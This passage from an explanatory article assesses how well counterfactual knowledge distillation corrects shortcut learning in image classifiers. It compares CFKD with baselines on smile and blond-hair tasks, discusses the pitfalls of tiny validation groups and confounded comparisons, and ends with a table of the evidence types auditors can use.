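The symmetric smile classifier scored 94% on its validation images but was barely more accurate than chance on balanced test images, because it had learned little besides the watermark. CFKD raised worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 51.2% for this classifier and from 1.0% to 84.4% for the asymmetric one. For blond hair, it raised worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 52.1% in the symmetric version and from 40.6% to 67.9% in the asymmetric one. RR-ClArC reached 55.8% in the symmetric blond-hair version, but this is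 only six more photographs correct than CFKD.

CFKD had the best average in six of the nine tasks, though the comparison partly favours it. Its teacher was a network trained on data without the planted correlation, used in place of a human. CFKD therefore didn't need group labels, but it benefited indirectly from balanced data that the other methods lacked. DFR was at a disadvantage because it normally uses fresh photographs, but here it had 32 that the network had already trained on in most tasks. The network usually classified nearly all of them correctly before the correction began, so DFR could learn little from them. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

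### Two photographs per group

The validation set had 200 images, and each rare group had only two. One more correct prediction in such a group raises its accuracy by 50 points and the average group accuracy by 12.5. In the symmetric versions, a classifier that classifies about 40% of the exceptions correctly will get all four right about once in 40 attempts. A researcher who tries 100 settings and keeps the one with the best validation score is therefore likely to choose one that scored well by chance.

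P-ClArC can remove the shortcut's direction at different layers of the network. For asymmetric blond hair, removing it at the first layer gave the best validation result, but removing it at the sixth gave the best test result.

Errors in the group labels made the problem worse. For the symmetric smile task, the average group accuracy of RR-ClArC fell from 68.7% with correct labels to 57.0% with labels from SpRAy. Another setting, trained with the same faulty labels, would have done about as well as the best setting with correct labels, but this didn't show in validation because two of the groups were mislabelled. Feedback accuracy doesn't require rare photographs, but it depends on the teacher's judgement.

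### What an improvement proves

Most of the CFKD figures had already appeared in the October 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues. Delzer co-wrote both papers and many of the numbers are identical, so the papers don't independently confirm each other. Their differences show how much a baseline can depend on its set-up. DFR reached 77.5% on symmetric blond hair in October but 73.1% in April, so CFKD's lead over it was either 1.6 or 6.0 points.

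In one of several further experiments in the October paper, a teacher accepted or rejected edits at random. On the squares task, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, while a human teacher, the network teacher and a teacher that checked where the image had changed all improved it. So whether edited images help depends on their labels. But because random labels do harm, the experiment doesn't show how much correctly labelled images unrelated to the shortcut would help.

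Comparing CFKD with ordinary data augmentation is more informative. Bender and colleagues used a diffusion model to make random variations of the training photographs, without looking for the classifier's weaknesses. For smiles, this raised average group accuracy from 51.3% to 63.1%, about two fifths of the gain from CFKD. It had no effect for blond hair, so CFKD's improvement there is better evidence that the edits targeted the problem.

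CFKD also improved classifiers trained on data with no planted correlation. Bender and colleagues attribute this to the removal of other, unknown shortcuts, but the additional examples or the teacher's better knowledge of the task could also have helped. CFKD still worked when the planted correlation was perfect, because the edits could create the exceptions that the training data lacked.

Retraining doesn't prove that the individual edits were good explanations either. Replacing the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer with ACE gave almost the same result for smiles, 79.4% instead of 79.6%. Yet in the earlier test with a planted copyright tag, few of ACE's edits also flipped the prediction of an imitation of the classifier. Apparently a set of edits can improve a classifier even if many of them would mislead a person. The choice of method mattered more on the squares, where ACE brought no improvement.

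Bender and colleagues also made new edits after retraining. Before retraining, edits of smiles had changed the copyright tag, and edits of blond hair had added or removed make-up. Afterwards, the smile edits changed the expression and the blond-hair edits changed the hair. This fits the rise in group accuracy. However, the classifier had just learned to resist the earlier kind of edit, made with the same method, so the new edits had to change something else. The unedited test photographs are stronger evidence because neither the generator nor the teacher had altered them.

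If worst-group accuracy rises on such photographs, and random variations don't have the same effect, the suspected shortcut probably caused some of the errors. In the blond-hair task, this supports only a broad diagnosis, because the improvement could come from relying less on make-up, beards or both. If accuracy doesn't rise, the diagnosis may still be right. CFKD brought no improvement on asymmetric Camelyon17, even though the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves. They inspected the edits but couldn't find out why.

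| Evidence | What it can confirm | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by group | The classifier does worse on real people who don't fit the suspected pattern | Several features may differ between the groups, and label errors or chance can distort small ones |
| Class prototypes | What a typical member of each class looks like to the classifier | Features that both prototypes share may not affect the decision |
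| Single heatmaps | The prediction depends on a particular area, such as a corner with a watermark | Overlapping features look the same, and the map may highlight an artefact that the classifier ignores |
| Clustered heatmaps | The classifier may treat two sets of images in one class differently | Rare or complex shortcuts may not form a cluster, and other differences between images may form one |
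| Concept tests | The classifier responds to a concept that the auditor supplies | They miss anything the auditor doesn't think of, and may miss subtle artefacts such as blur |
| Training-example rankings | Training images with the artefact influenced a prediction | The auditor must already have chosen a test image with the artefact |
| Retraining on edits | Weakening the suspected link reduces errors on real photographs | Extra data or the teacher's knowledge may explain a gain, and poor edits may explain a failure |
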